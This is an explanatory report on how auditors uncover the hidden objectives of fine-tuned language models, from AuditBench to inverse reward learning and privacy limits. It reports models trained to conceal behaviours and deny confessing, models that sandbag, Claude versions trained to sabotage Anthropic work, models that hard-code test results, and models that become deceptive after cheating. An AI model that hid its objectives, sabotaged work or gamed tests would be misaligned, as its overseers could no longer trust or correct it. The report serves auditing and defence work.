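With plain chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it complete raw text, sample the user's turn or prefill replies didn't help, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%. When a helper model generated up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results, success rose to 58.0% with raw text completion, 53.2% with user-turn sampling and 51.6% with prefilling.

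Most of this improvement came from the models trained on documents. Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time on those with the milder training against confession and 82.6% of the time on those with the harsher training. These models had learned their behaviour from raw text about themselves, so when the agent gave them the beginning of a raw text, they tended to write more text of the same kind, which is closer to extraction than to questioning.

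The gains were much smaller on models trained on demonstrations. With the harsher training against confession, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the agent worse. The retailer's contractor supposedly trained on support transcripts, which are demonstrations, so the 86.6% is weak evidence about his model.

One exception was a model trained on demonstrations. When a helper sampled user turns from it, the model kept generating users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to discover the model's favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers in 14 of 16 runs, whereas plain chat had rarely revealed it. If the contractor's model kept generating customers of one kind, the auditor would know which customers to impersonate.

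#### Why more access didn't help

The white-box tools, which need the model's weights, did worse than the best black-box tools. On the easiest models, which were trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the harsher training, they lowered it by more than three points. One white-box tool, which pushes the model's activations toward honesty, cut the agent's overall success rate to 22.3% because it made the model report faults it didn't have.

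Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw output of white-box tools was too long and noisy for the agent to use without heavy filtering. A sentence written by the model is easier to interpret than a list of active features. One model they tested cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A white-box tool correctly pointed to features for competitive programming, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

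Access to the weights may still be useful to an auditor. None of these white-box tools compared the model with its base model. Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens does, and it far outperformed prompting on their own test models. *AuditBench* also counts raw text completion and having the model generate user turns as black-box techniques, but an auditor with only a chat window can't use either. The plain-chat agent comes closest to that auditor's level of access, but even it could write its own system prompts.

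#### Unused evidence

The agent often failed to use good evidence. In two-thirds of the runs where it had to write its own prompts for raw text completion, it never tried the tool. With prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway. The helper contributed mainly by doing this work automatically.

Evidence could also distract the agent, whose success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when it received summaries of 50 Petri conversations. It identified one behaviour, agreeing with users who were wrong, in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents that had read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often, and many used those questions to pursue suspicions taken from Petri. In another case, the summaries plainly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation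 went on, but the agent attributed this to flattery.

A human auditor could easily make the same mistakes. She should plan her scenarios before reading any tool's output and run all of them even if the first few suggest an answer.

#### Ten guesses

The agent's success rate was 58.0%, but if each successful run contained one correct guess, only about 6% of all its guesses were correct, and under 4% with plain chat. Some of the other guesses may have described real quirks of the underlying Llama model, which the researchers hadn't removed. Still, an auditor who gave the retailer one correct accusation and nine wrong ones would not have helped it much.

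The guesses are useful as leads because checking a specific guess is much easier than thinking of it. The auditor can turn each one into a prediction, such as "the model mentions the returns deadline less often when the item is expensive", and check it on new prompts in both the contractor's model and the base model.

*AuditBench* also can't provide a false positive rate, because all its models had a hidden behaviour. Harmless models can look very suspicious. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors relied mostly on outputs to find models that deliberately underperformed. They flagged all three harmless models and missed one that was underperforming on purpose.

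Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, got a better result on an easier task. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An agent held about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a researcher then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, though he still thought there was some chance that the harmless models were saboteurs.

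The agent's own report identified only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two and nearly always flagged it in its notes on individual conversations, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them. The harmless models also misbehaved erratically, so average scores didn't separate them from the two subtler saboteurs. The researcher found most of his evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations himself, and the retailer's auditor should do the same.

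He missed one piece of evidence that didn't come from a conversation. Given the words "The next time I'm deployed," one of the saboteurs continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. The experimenters had removed the instruction to sabotage from its training data, so it wasn't repeating that instruction from memory.

### With the training file in hand

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service has an advantage over the retailer, because customers upload their training data to it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an agent the training data, the base model and the fine-tuned model. The agent could read the data, question both models and run safety tests before scoring the fine-tuning job's risk from 0 to 10. They used it to audit eight models fine-tuned to get around safety measures and five harmless ones, 20 times each.

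With all its tools, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful fine-tuning at a false positive rate of 1%. An agent that could only question the two models detected 1.4% at the same false positive rate, with an AUC of 0.563, while one that could only read the file detected 23.1%. The file was essential because many of the harmful models misbehaved only when prompted in a particular way, which the agent had to learn from the data.

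The 1% false alarm rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single false alarm in 100 audits, 20 on each of five harmless models. When the experimenters raised the threshold enough to eliminate that false alarm, the detection rate fell from 56.2% to 6.2%, or from about 90 of the 160 audits of harmful models to about 10. They also measured detection and false alarms on the same audits they used to set the threshold, which tends to make a test look better than it is.

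Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of about 5%. They weren't independent, because 20 audits of one model mostly show how the agent reacts to that model. If one in three harmless fine-tuning jobs had a feature that regularly causes false alarms, a random sample of five jobs would include no such job about 13% of the time. A provider that handles thousands of jobs would need to test the agent on far more than five harmless ones before blocking anyone's model.

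Pooling audits may also help here. When another agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving a score, using only the file and questions to the models, it detected 49.4% of the harmful fine-tuning with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. But this result depends on the same five harmless models.

Some of the high scores for harmless models were arguably correct. A model fine-tuned on text in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though nobody had intended this. The agent was rating how dangerous the resulting model was, which is weak evidence of the customer's objective. Similarly, the retailer's model could have become reluctant to give refunds because the staff in the old transcripts were. The training file would help the auditor find out whether this happened, and the retailer should make the contractor hand it over.

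### Asking the model about itself

The auditor can also ask the model whether it discourages refunds. Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuned models can sometimes describe behaviour they have learned, even when the training data contained only examples of it and no description. For instance, a model trained to make risky choices may describe itself as fond of risk.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang et al., 2026) calls models' ability to report their own objectives unreliable. As with LiRA, the strength of the evidence is a ratio, here the probability of an admission from a model that has the objective divided by the probability of one from a model that doesn't.

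Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, put 22 yes-or-no questions to the rebuilt 52-bias model and to the ordinary Llama model it came from. Both models said they had a hidden objective, which was true only of the 52-bias model. But both answered no when asked whether they had a *secret* objective. In total, the ordinary model falsely said yes to having four things, including a goal that it was not supposed to disclose to users.

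The 52-bias model denied eight of eleven things that were true of it, including that its training had taught it to exploit particular biases. The ordinary Llama had also said two of its three correct admissions about itself. The 52-bias model also falsely claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world.

Models differ a lot in how often they falsely confess. In another test, Cooney and colleagues asked untrained models about four *AuditBench* behaviours, with 40 questions on each. Llama falsely confessed on 17.5% to 20% of the questions, and two newer Qwen models on no more than 2.5%. If the contractor's model answers yes to a fifth of the auditor's questions about refunds, that is not evidence of a trained behaviour if the model is based on that Llama, but could be good evidence if it is based on one of those Qwen models, so she should always ask the base model the same questions.

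#### After training not to confess

A denial is even weaker evidence if the contractor may have trained the model to deny. A model trained this way denies an accusation whether or not it is true, so its denial gives the auditor no information. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) asked the rebuilt 52-bias model to review its own biased answers, and it never admitted to exploiting a bias.

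The retailer's auditor can sometimes get around this by setting a task that the hidden behaviour would affect, without asking about the behaviour itself. Cooney and colleagues trained models to assume that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asked directly, one of these models said it had no information, but it used the feminine form when asked to translate "I was very pleased" into French. The auditor might ask the contractor's model to choose the better of two replies to a customer who wants a refund, or to write advice for a new employee.

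If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the reasoning may reveal more than the answer. Cooney and colleagues tried four lie detectors on 13 models trained to deny a hidden behaviour. A language model that read the reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing. The other three, which used token probabilities or internal activations, scored between 0.50 and 0.65. However, the experimenters had deliberately trained models that mentioned the behaviour in their reasoning, which made the task easier for the detector that read it. A contractor could also hide the reasoning from the retailer.

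Other methods published in 2026 can recover admissions from models that no longer make them, but all of them require the weights. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model to each have a known habit, then trained a single small adapter that makes each copy describe its own habit. An auditor can attach the adapter to any other model fine-tuned from the same base and ask it what it has learned. Across 100 questions, the 52-bias model admitted to 16 of its biases with the adapter and two without it.

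With the adapter, *AuditBench*'s agent succeeded 59% of the time, about as often as with raw text completion and a helper. But the adapter causes many false reports. When attached to a model without such habits, it tends to describe habits from its own training. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, roughly halved the rate of false reports with an adapter made for one model. That adapter detected all seven behaviours they had implanted, but an auditor needs the model's training data to make one.

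Dietz and colleagues let the model answer normally, then switch on an adapter that reports whether anything was wrong with each answer. On the 52-bias model, the best version flagged 96.6% of biased answers and correctly passed 95.3% of clean ones. An ordinary Llama given the same answers flagged only 46.1% of the biased ones, so the adapter was evidently using information that wasn't in the text. Some of the adapter's reports also named the bias, such as adding a country's population in brackets. If the contractor won't share the weights, the retailer could ask him to run such an adapter while the auditor watches.

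The 52-bias model never stated that it was trying to please reward models, even with the adapter that revealed 16 biases. The retailer's auditor could similarly have good evidence that the model suggests repairs first, leaves out the returns deadline and ends conversations early, without knowing its objective. Either a contractor who wanted fewer refunds or one who only wanted shorter chats might have produced that combination. To choose between these explanations, the auditor would have to infer the reward from the behaviour, as inverse reinforcement learning attempts to do.

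## Reconstructing the reward, and why several objectives fit the same evidence

*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. Here, the model suggests repairs first and ends conversations early, and the auditor looks for a reward that would explain this. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed the method partly for learning skills from an expert and partly for finding out what reward a natural system maximises. The second use is closer to an audit.

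### A reward from two probabilities

Developers who use reinforcement learning on a language model usually reward good answers and also penalise the model for moving away from its base. For a given prompt x, training then looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β × average of log(π(y | x) / π_base(y | x))

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y, π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives that answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both averages are over answers from the model being trained.

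Suppose training has found the best possible model, π_ft. Giving answer y slightly more probability would change the total at a rate of

r(x, y) − β log(π_ft(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) − β

This rate must be the same for every answer. If it were higher for one answer than for another, training could still improve the total by shifting probability from the second to the first. Calling everything that is the same for all answers C(x) and rearranging gives

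r(x, y) = β log(π_ft(y | x) / π_base(y | x)) + C(x)

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) built the training method in *Direct Preference Optimization* on this equation. The method widens the margin between a better and a worse answer, and that margin is the difference between the answers' rewards, apart from a factor of β.

Say a customer writes that her table arrived scratched. The base model suggests a repair with probability 0.2 and offers a refund with the same probability. After fine-tuning, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1. If β is 0.1, the reward for the repair is 0.1 × log 2, or about 0.07, plus C(x). The reward for the refund is 0.1 × log 0.5, or about −0.07, plus the same C(x). The reward for the repair is therefore about 0.14 higher.

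The auditor doesn't know β, though. If it was 0.01, the difference was only 0.014. She can still conclude that the repair earned more, and she can compare this difference with others from the same model. She doesn't know C(x) either, so the two rewards might have been 0.14 and 0, or 5.14 and 5. Rafailov and colleagues show that two rewards lead to the same best model if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. If the contractor's scoring rule took ten points off every conversation about refunds, whatever the reply, that part of the rule would not affect the model's answers.

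The auditor needs grey-box access to both models to use the equation directly. With only a chat window, she can sample 200 replies from each model and sort them into repairs, refunds and everything else. If the base model gave 40 repairs and 40 refunds, and the contractor's model gave 80 and 20, the estimate would again be 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.20. Since each group contains many different replies, the estimate compares a kind of average reward for each group, weighted towards its highest-reward wordings.

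The equation also assumes that training finished. If the contractor stopped when the probabilities were only 0.3 and 0.15, the auditor would calculate a difference of 0.07, half the true one. If every answer had moved half as far, this error would hardly matter, because it would look like a larger β. But training may have gone much further on common complaints than on rare ones, and it never rewarded answers that the model didn't try.

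A more basic problem is that the equation yields a reward for any pair of models. If the contractor trained the model only on transcripts, there was no reward, and the calculation mostly measures which replies the retailer's staff used to give.

### Learning a reward from samples

An auditor can also train a reward model on text from the two models. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt in *Insights from the Inverse*, using two small Pythia models. They used reinforcement learning to make the models less toxic, with a toxicity classifier as the reward, and then tried to recover that reward. To do this, they trained a new scoring layer on top of the unchanged base model to score non-toxic text above toxic text, with a heavier penalty for misordered pairs.

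The recovered rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the 70-million-parameter model and 89% for the 410-million-parameter model. But in the researchers' breakdown of errors, the smaller model's reward correctly classified only half of the toxic test sentences and 99.2% of the non-toxic ones, which on a balanced test is an accuracy of about 75%.

They also knew in advance that the reward was about toxicity and chose their examples accordingly. If the auditor sorted the retailer's chats into those that discourage refunds and those that don't, the same procedure would give her a good detector of discouragement, whatever the contractor had rewarded. The procedure would also fail if he had barely trained the model. In runs where reinforcement learning had hardly changed the smaller model's toxicity, the recovered reward was right 50% of the time, no better than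 guessing. A follow-up from the same group, *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on the pairs that the recovered reward gets wrong or barely separates, and reports better results than earlier methods on detoxified models.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, don't need to sort the answers by subject, because the only label they use is which model wrote each one. Their method needs samples from the fine-tuned model and its base, and nothing else from either. For each prompt, they collect one answer from the fine-tuned model and four from the base. A separate network gives each of the five a score, R, and training teaches it to pick out the fine-tuned model's answer. The probability it assigns to answer i is

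exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂) + … + exp(R₅))

This recovers the same log ratio as before. In a simpler example, the set has one answer from each model to the complaint about the scratched table, one suggesting a repair and the other offering a refund. The chance that the fine-tuned model wrote the repair and the base wrote the refund is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. The odds are four to one that the repair came from the fine-tuned model, so a well-trained network scores it log 4, or about 1.39, above the refund. Multiplying by a β of 0.1 gives 0.14 again. The auditor still doesn't know β or C(x), but she no longer needs token probabilities.

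To test the accuracy of this method, Beigi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with five known reward models in turn. The rank correlation between the recovered and real rewards was 0.81 to 0.89, where 1 means they put answers in the same order. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 or more for all five, but the detailed results contradict this.) The two rewards agreed on the order of 83.8% to 87.8% of pairs, and so disagreed on about one in seven. They agreed more closely on which answers belonged in the top tenth.

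Beigi and colleagues then trained new models on the recovered rewards. When GPT-4 compared their answers with those of the original fine-tuned models, it preferred the new models' answers 45.8% to 49.2% of the time, so they were nearly as good. This is strong evidence that the recovered reward explains the behaviour, but weaker evidence that it is the original reward, because direct preference optimisation copied the behaviour slightly better without learning a separate reward. Beigi and colleagues concede that their method doesn't have to find the reward used in training, only one that accounts for the change from the base model.

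The retailer could try this with its own customers' messages. The default of 50,000 pairs of answers gave a correlation of 0.89, and 5,000 pairs still gave 0.79. An auditor might be able to send that many messages through a chat window, provided she can run the base model herself.

Because the reward network is her own, she can also look inside it without seeing the contractor's weights. Beigi and colleagues split a reward network's score into a sum of contributions from separate features, each responding to a recognisable pattern in the text. They then looked for features that contributed far more than usual to the scores of answers already known to earn high rewards for bad reasons. In a model that had learned to earn reward by being long-winded, they found 22 such features, including some for repeating a point and some for unnecessary caveats.

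This step needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it less useful for problems nobody has anticipated. For the refunds, the staff could supply the examples. But if a feature for suggesting repairs stood out, the auditor would know only that the model's replies had changed in that direction, not whether the contractor had rewarded repairs or something that usually comes with them.

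### Why behaviour doesn't settle the reward

Not knowing β or C(x) is fairly harmless, because neither affects which answer to a prompt is better, but other ambiguities do. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, a reward of zero for everything makes all behaviour equally good, so it fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell found that a large set of rewards can make the same behaviour optimal. They suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. That gives the auditor a single answer, but the contractor had no reason to choose his reward that way.

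Joselowitz and colleagues saw the same thing in practice. Eight versions of their recovered reward, saved at different points in one training run, were about equally good at classifying toxic text. Some did this by giving toxic text very low scores, others by giving non-toxic text very high scores. The researchers consider this variety a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits her. But it is a nuisance for an auditor who wants to know whether the contractor punished refunds or rewarded repairs.

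Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects the two. An observer who sees only the behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward without assumptions about the planner.

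Their proof is about people, but it carries over to a fine-tuned model if training takes the place of the planner. Each row of the table would explain the retailer's model completely:

| What the contractor rewarded | What training did with the reward |
|---|---|
| Exactly what the model now does | Maximised it |
| The opposite of what the model now does | Minimised it |
| Nothing | Ignored it and produced this behaviour anyway |

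Armstrong and Mindermann show that an auditor can't rule out the last two rows, even if they seem silly, by preferring the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner together. Once a program describes the behaviour, it needs only a few more lines to produce any row of the table. A realistic explanation, with a sensible reward and a detailed account of where training fell short, takes much longer to describe. For any explanation, reversing both the reward and the planner gives another of almost the same length.

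More observation doesn't help, because several rewards fit the behaviour even when the observer knows it perfectly. She also needs assumptions about what counts as a sensible reward or a competent planner, and she can't get these from the behaviour alone.

### Narrowing the candidates

An auditor of a language model is better placed than an observer of humans because she knows much about the planner. Standard training methods increase reward, and she can ask the contractor which one he used. If she assumes that he ran it competently, she can rule out the second row of the table. She can rule out the third by comparing the model with its base. If the reward were zero and training penalized departures from the base model, the best model would be the base itself, so a contractor who trained this way and ended up with a different model must have rewarded something.

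That leaves rewards that happen to agree in the situations she has looked at. Fewer refunds and shorter chats are both sensible aims, and neither is much simpler than the other. Refusing a refund may also be the quickest way to end most conversations, in which case the retailer's logs can't separate them. The auditor should create situations in which the two aims conflict:

| Situation | If the contractor rewarded fewer refunds | If he rewarded shorter chats |
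|---|---|---|
| The customer will leave if the model refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| The customer will argue until she gets a refund | Keeps arguing | Refunds her quickly |
| The customer wants a long explanation and no money | Explains | Cuts her short |

Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Amin and Singh showing that this kind of ambiguity disappears if someone can observe optimal behaviour in every possible version of the environment. The auditor can't observe every version, but trying three or four well-chosen situations on both models through a chat window may be enough to reject one explanation. However, the contractor's training may never have included customers like the ones in these situations, and the model's replies to them may reflect no reward at all.

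In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models short scenes in which, for example, someone has baked a cake worth one star out of five and asks for an opinion. The model chose among eight replies, such as a plain insult, a compliment or a polite "not amazing". The researchers assumed that a speaker weighs three things: being informative, being kind, and appearing to care about both. They calculated which weights best fitted the model's choices.

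The method worked on closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI because it needs only their answers. When the researchers told the models to be informative or kind, the weights moved in the expected direction. The auditor could estimate weights for avoiding refunds, keeping chats short and satisfying the customer in the same way. But the method can't discover an aim she left out of the formula. If the contractor had rewarded selling extended warranties and she hadn't included that aim, the method would spread its effect across the aims she had listed.

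Murthy and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models in several ways and found that the base model seemed to affect the final weights more than the feedback data or the training method. A low weight on satisfying customers may therefore come from the base model rather than from anything the contractor did.

She would also do well to report a range of possible rewards instead of the single best one. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, give each feature of an answer a weight in the reward and start with a wide bell curve of possible values for each weight. For every pair of answers, one from each model, they assume that

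P(the fine-tuned model's answer is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × difference in reward))

where α is a constant. Bayes' theorem then makes weights that fit the pairs more likely and the others less. A curve that stays wide after all the data is in means that very different weights fit about equally well. They add the data in rounds and check that the curves get narrower. They also plant irrelevant keywords in the text, because a good reward model should become less certain when it meets something strange.

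But the curves cover only rewards of the form that Bou and colleagues assumed. More data nearly always narrows them, even if the real reward had a different form or there was no reward. The auditor would see a wide curve if refusals and short chats always went together in the samples, and she would know to design better tests. But if she had forgotten to include extended warranties in the formula, she could get a narrow curve around the wrong answer.

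### When the training data doesn't explain the model

The contractor might hand over his whole training file, but even that may not show her what the model learned. In another experiment from 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests whose answers contained insecure code and didn't warn the user about it. The model then misbehaved on questions that had nothing to do with code. For example, it praised the idea of AI enslaving humanity and gave dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, it misbehaved about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o practically never did. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Bou and colleagues cite it as a sign of how little an audit of surface behaviour may reveal.

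An auditor who read those 6,000 examples would have found the insecure code but would probably not have predicted the wider misbehaviour. The stated purpose of the code mattered as much as the code. When Betley's team changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the answers contained the same kind of code, but the wider misbehaviour did not appear.

Anthropic reported something similar with reinforcement learning in November 2025. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage work in other settings. When Anthropic stated in the training prompts that cheating was acceptable, the models still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour went away. The scoring rule was the same in both cases, so recovering it perfectly would not show an auditor which kind of model she had.

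Sometimes a person reading the data would find nothing wrong with it. Also in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a second copy of the same base model on the rest. The second model chose the owl about 60% of the time when asked for its favourite animal, up from 12%. The researchers named this effect *subliminal learning* and found that it could also pass on misaligned behaviour. It generally failed when the two models had different bases. That fits their explanation that a model trained to imitate another with the same base, on any text, moves towards that model's weights and so picks up its other behaviours.

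If the contractor used a language model to write or clean up the support transcripts, the retailer's model may have inherited its reluctance about refunds from that model in this way, even if the file contains no reluctant replies. The auditor should ask the contractor which model he used and whether it shares a base with the one he delivered. If he won't answer, a recurring Dr. Elena Rodriguez in the recovered text may be evidence that he used a language model.

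### Intent, reward and learned behaviour

People use "objective" to mean what the developer wanted, what training rewarded, or what the model learned to do. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) distinguishes these as the user's intentions, the reward model and the policy. It points out that a reward can fail to capture the intentions, and that a policy can separately fail to follow the reward.

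Armstrong and Mindermann mention a well-known case of the first failure. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent found that it could score highly by crashing round in circles, and never finished the course. Anyone inferring the reward from its behaviour could have correctly concluded that it earned points for something other than finishing, but not that the developers wanted the boat to go in circles. The developers had used the score that came with the game as the reward. The retailer's contractor could have made the same mistake by rewarding short chats because he thought customers like quick answers.

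In this report, the objective is what the contractor wanted, and most of an auditor's evidence bears on it only indirectly:

| Evidence | What it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in test situations, or an agent's confirmed guesses, as in *AuditBench* | What the model learned | Whether anyone rewarded it |
| The log ratio, or a reward recovered with *IR³* | How the model changed from its base | Which reward caused the change, if there was one |
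| Training text, extracted or disclosed | What the model learned from | What it learned, and why the contractor chose that text |
| The scoring program or reward model | What training rewarded | Whether the model learned it, and whether he foresaw the effect |
| Emails, specifications, instructions to the people rating answers | What the contractor wanted | Whether training achieved it |

Black-box access gives the auditor the first two rows and part of the third. Leaked reinforcement-learning questions belong in the third row. An admission by the model belongs in the first row because, at best, it describes what the model learned.

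For the last two rows she depends on the contractor's records. If she can have only one, the scoring program is more valuable, because she can run it on her own test conversations and see whether it gives higher scores to repairs or merely to short chats. If it takes points off for every refund, the contractor will find it hard to say that the model's reluctance to give refunds was an accident. If it counts only the length of the chat, what matters is what he knew. The training logs may help show whether he watched the refund rate fall for three weeks and delivered the model anyway, or never measured it.

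## Privacy protection and data protection law

A hospital might fine-tune a model on letters from its HIV clinic to draft new ones. An auditor who shows that a particular patient's letter was in the training data also shows that the patient attends the clinic, which reveals an illness even if she recovers none of the letter's text. The hospital can train the model in a way that makes it much harder to tell whose letters were used, but the auditor will then also struggle to show that the hospital used letters from patients who had refused permission.

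### The limit on membership tests

The strongest protection of this kind is *differential privacy*, a property of the training procedure. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one record, and any set S of models that training might produce. The procedure M is differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Differential privacy limits the factor by which a single record can change the probability of any result. The parameter ε sets this limit, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding it. Developers usually train models with differential privacy by capping each example's influence on the weights at every step (*clipping*) and then adding random noise.

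The limit on membership tests follows directly. Let D contain the patient's letter and D′ lack it, and let S be all the models on which the auditor's test would flag the letter. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This holds for every test, including one that uses the weights. The table shows the highest possible true positive rates when δ is negligible.

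| ε | At a false positive rate of 1% | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.02% |
| 5 | No useful limit | 0.15% |
| 8 | No useful limit | 3% |

At ε = 1, a flag can multiply the odds that the hospital used the letter by at most 2.7. An auditor who thought this 50% likely before the flag could be at most 73% confident after it. At ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at a false positive rate of 1% the formula caps the true positive rate at 2,981%, which rules nothing out because no rate can exceed 100%.

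Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, give a similar limit for extraction. The chance of recovering a secret is at most e^ε × κ + δ, where κ is the chance of guessing it without the model, so the same guarantee protects a secret less well if it is easy to guess. With one guess at a random eight-digit patient number, κ is one in 100 million, and even at ε = 8 the limit is only 0.003%. If the secret is instead the patient's diagnosis, one of 20 equally common illnesses, κ is 5%. The limit is then about 14% at ε = 1, and at ε = 8 the formula gives more than 100%, so it sets no limit.

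The guarantee also usually covers one record, and a patient may have many. With k copies of a record, the factor can grow to e^(kε). Che and colleagues calculate that, at ε = 1, the largest possible gap between the true and false positive rates is 46 percentage points for one copy, 63 for two and over 99 for ten. The hospital should therefore apply the guarantee to each patient, not to each letter.

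### Leakage and accuracy in practice

These limits describe the worst case, and real attacks may do less well. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on six datasets, with and without differential privacy. They attacked it with RMIA, using a reference model tuned on another part of the same data, and with a simpler test that needs only the base model for comparison. The table gives the average AUCs.

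| Attack | Data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMIA, tuned reference model | Like the pretraining data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| RMIA, tuned reference model | Unlike it | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Comparison with the base | Like the pretraining data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Comparison with the base | Unlike it | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

An auditor with only the base model would thus learn almost nothing about individual records at ε = 8. Data that resembled the pretraining data leaked more, even when the base model had never seen it. Full fine-tuning also leaked more than LoRA at ε = 8, where RMIA's average AUC was 0.77 to 0.80 with full fine-tuning and 0.64 to 0.71 with LoRA.

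The figures for ε = 0.1 look too high. If the guarantee held and the members and non-members were comparable, no attack should average much above 0.55. Something other than leakage probably contributed, such as a difference between the two groups or reporting only the best result from a range of attack settings. Marek and colleagues recommend values of ε below 0.1, but these figures only weakly support that recommendation.

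Noor and colleagues also repeated their experiment on planted email addresses and phone numbers with differential privacy, at ε = 5. They recovered none in 9,600 attempts, even when a detail appeared in 50 records. Differential privacy at that setting doesn't guarantee protection for a detail repeated 50 times, so the models leaked less than the theory allows.

The protection lowered accuracy considerably. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing gets about a third right, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 79% to 47% and Gemma-2's fell from 87% to 74%. Clipping without noise lowered accuracy only slightly but didn't reliably protect privacy. For one model, it raised the extraction rate at 50 copies from 62% to 83%.

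### What many records share

The retailer's refund problem is different, because the auditor can find it without identifying anyone. If a thousand transcripts show staff avoiding refunds, removing one hardly changes what the model learns, but differential privacy still allows a large change when all thousand are removed. At ε = 1, the factor for a thousand records is e^1000, which is effectively no limit. Che and colleagues list the memorisation of patterns across a whole dataset as a case with no proven bound yet.

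Noor and colleagues' experiment offers some evidence that a shared purpose survives differential privacy. One of the tasks they trained models to do was to list the personal details in a passage. With differential privacy, the four models scored between 0.63 and 0.83 on this task, where 1 is perfect, and none revealed a planted detail. An auditor could presumably have worked out the task by giving the models her own passages. But the base models may already have had some of this ability, and nobody tried to infer the objective. VaultGemma did no better than guessing on the sentence test, so a subtler aim might well have been lost.

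If noise had hidden a behaviour by keeping the model from learning it, the auditor would have missed little, because customers wouldn't have encountered the behaviour either. But the auditor could still have missed copied data, because the contractor could have copied the competitor's help pages and trained on them with so much noise that they left no trace.

Pooling results across pages can overcome moderate noise. As in the earlier calculation for the help pages, a thousand pages in each group are enough at an AUC of 0.55, the average for the simpler test at ε = 8 on data like the pretraining data. At an AUC of 0.51, the auditor would need roughly 25,000 pages in each group. Differential privacy could therefore keep the competitor from proving its claim in practice, even though it provides no guarantee for a collection that large.

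### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. It clearly covers the hospital's letters, but it covers the model only if the model still contains such information.

Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because its weights represent only statistical relationships between fragments of words. On that view, the law applies to users' inputs and the model's outputs, but not to the model itself. Ireland's authority pointed out that national regulators had no common position, and asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, for an opinion.

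In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the regulators rejected any general rule that models are anonymous. They reasoned that training can leave information about people "absorbed" in the weights even if the developer never meant the model to reveal it. Authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if both of the following are insignificantly likely for any person in the training data:

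- Someone extracts that person's data directly from the model.
- Someone obtains it through queries, deliberately or by accident.

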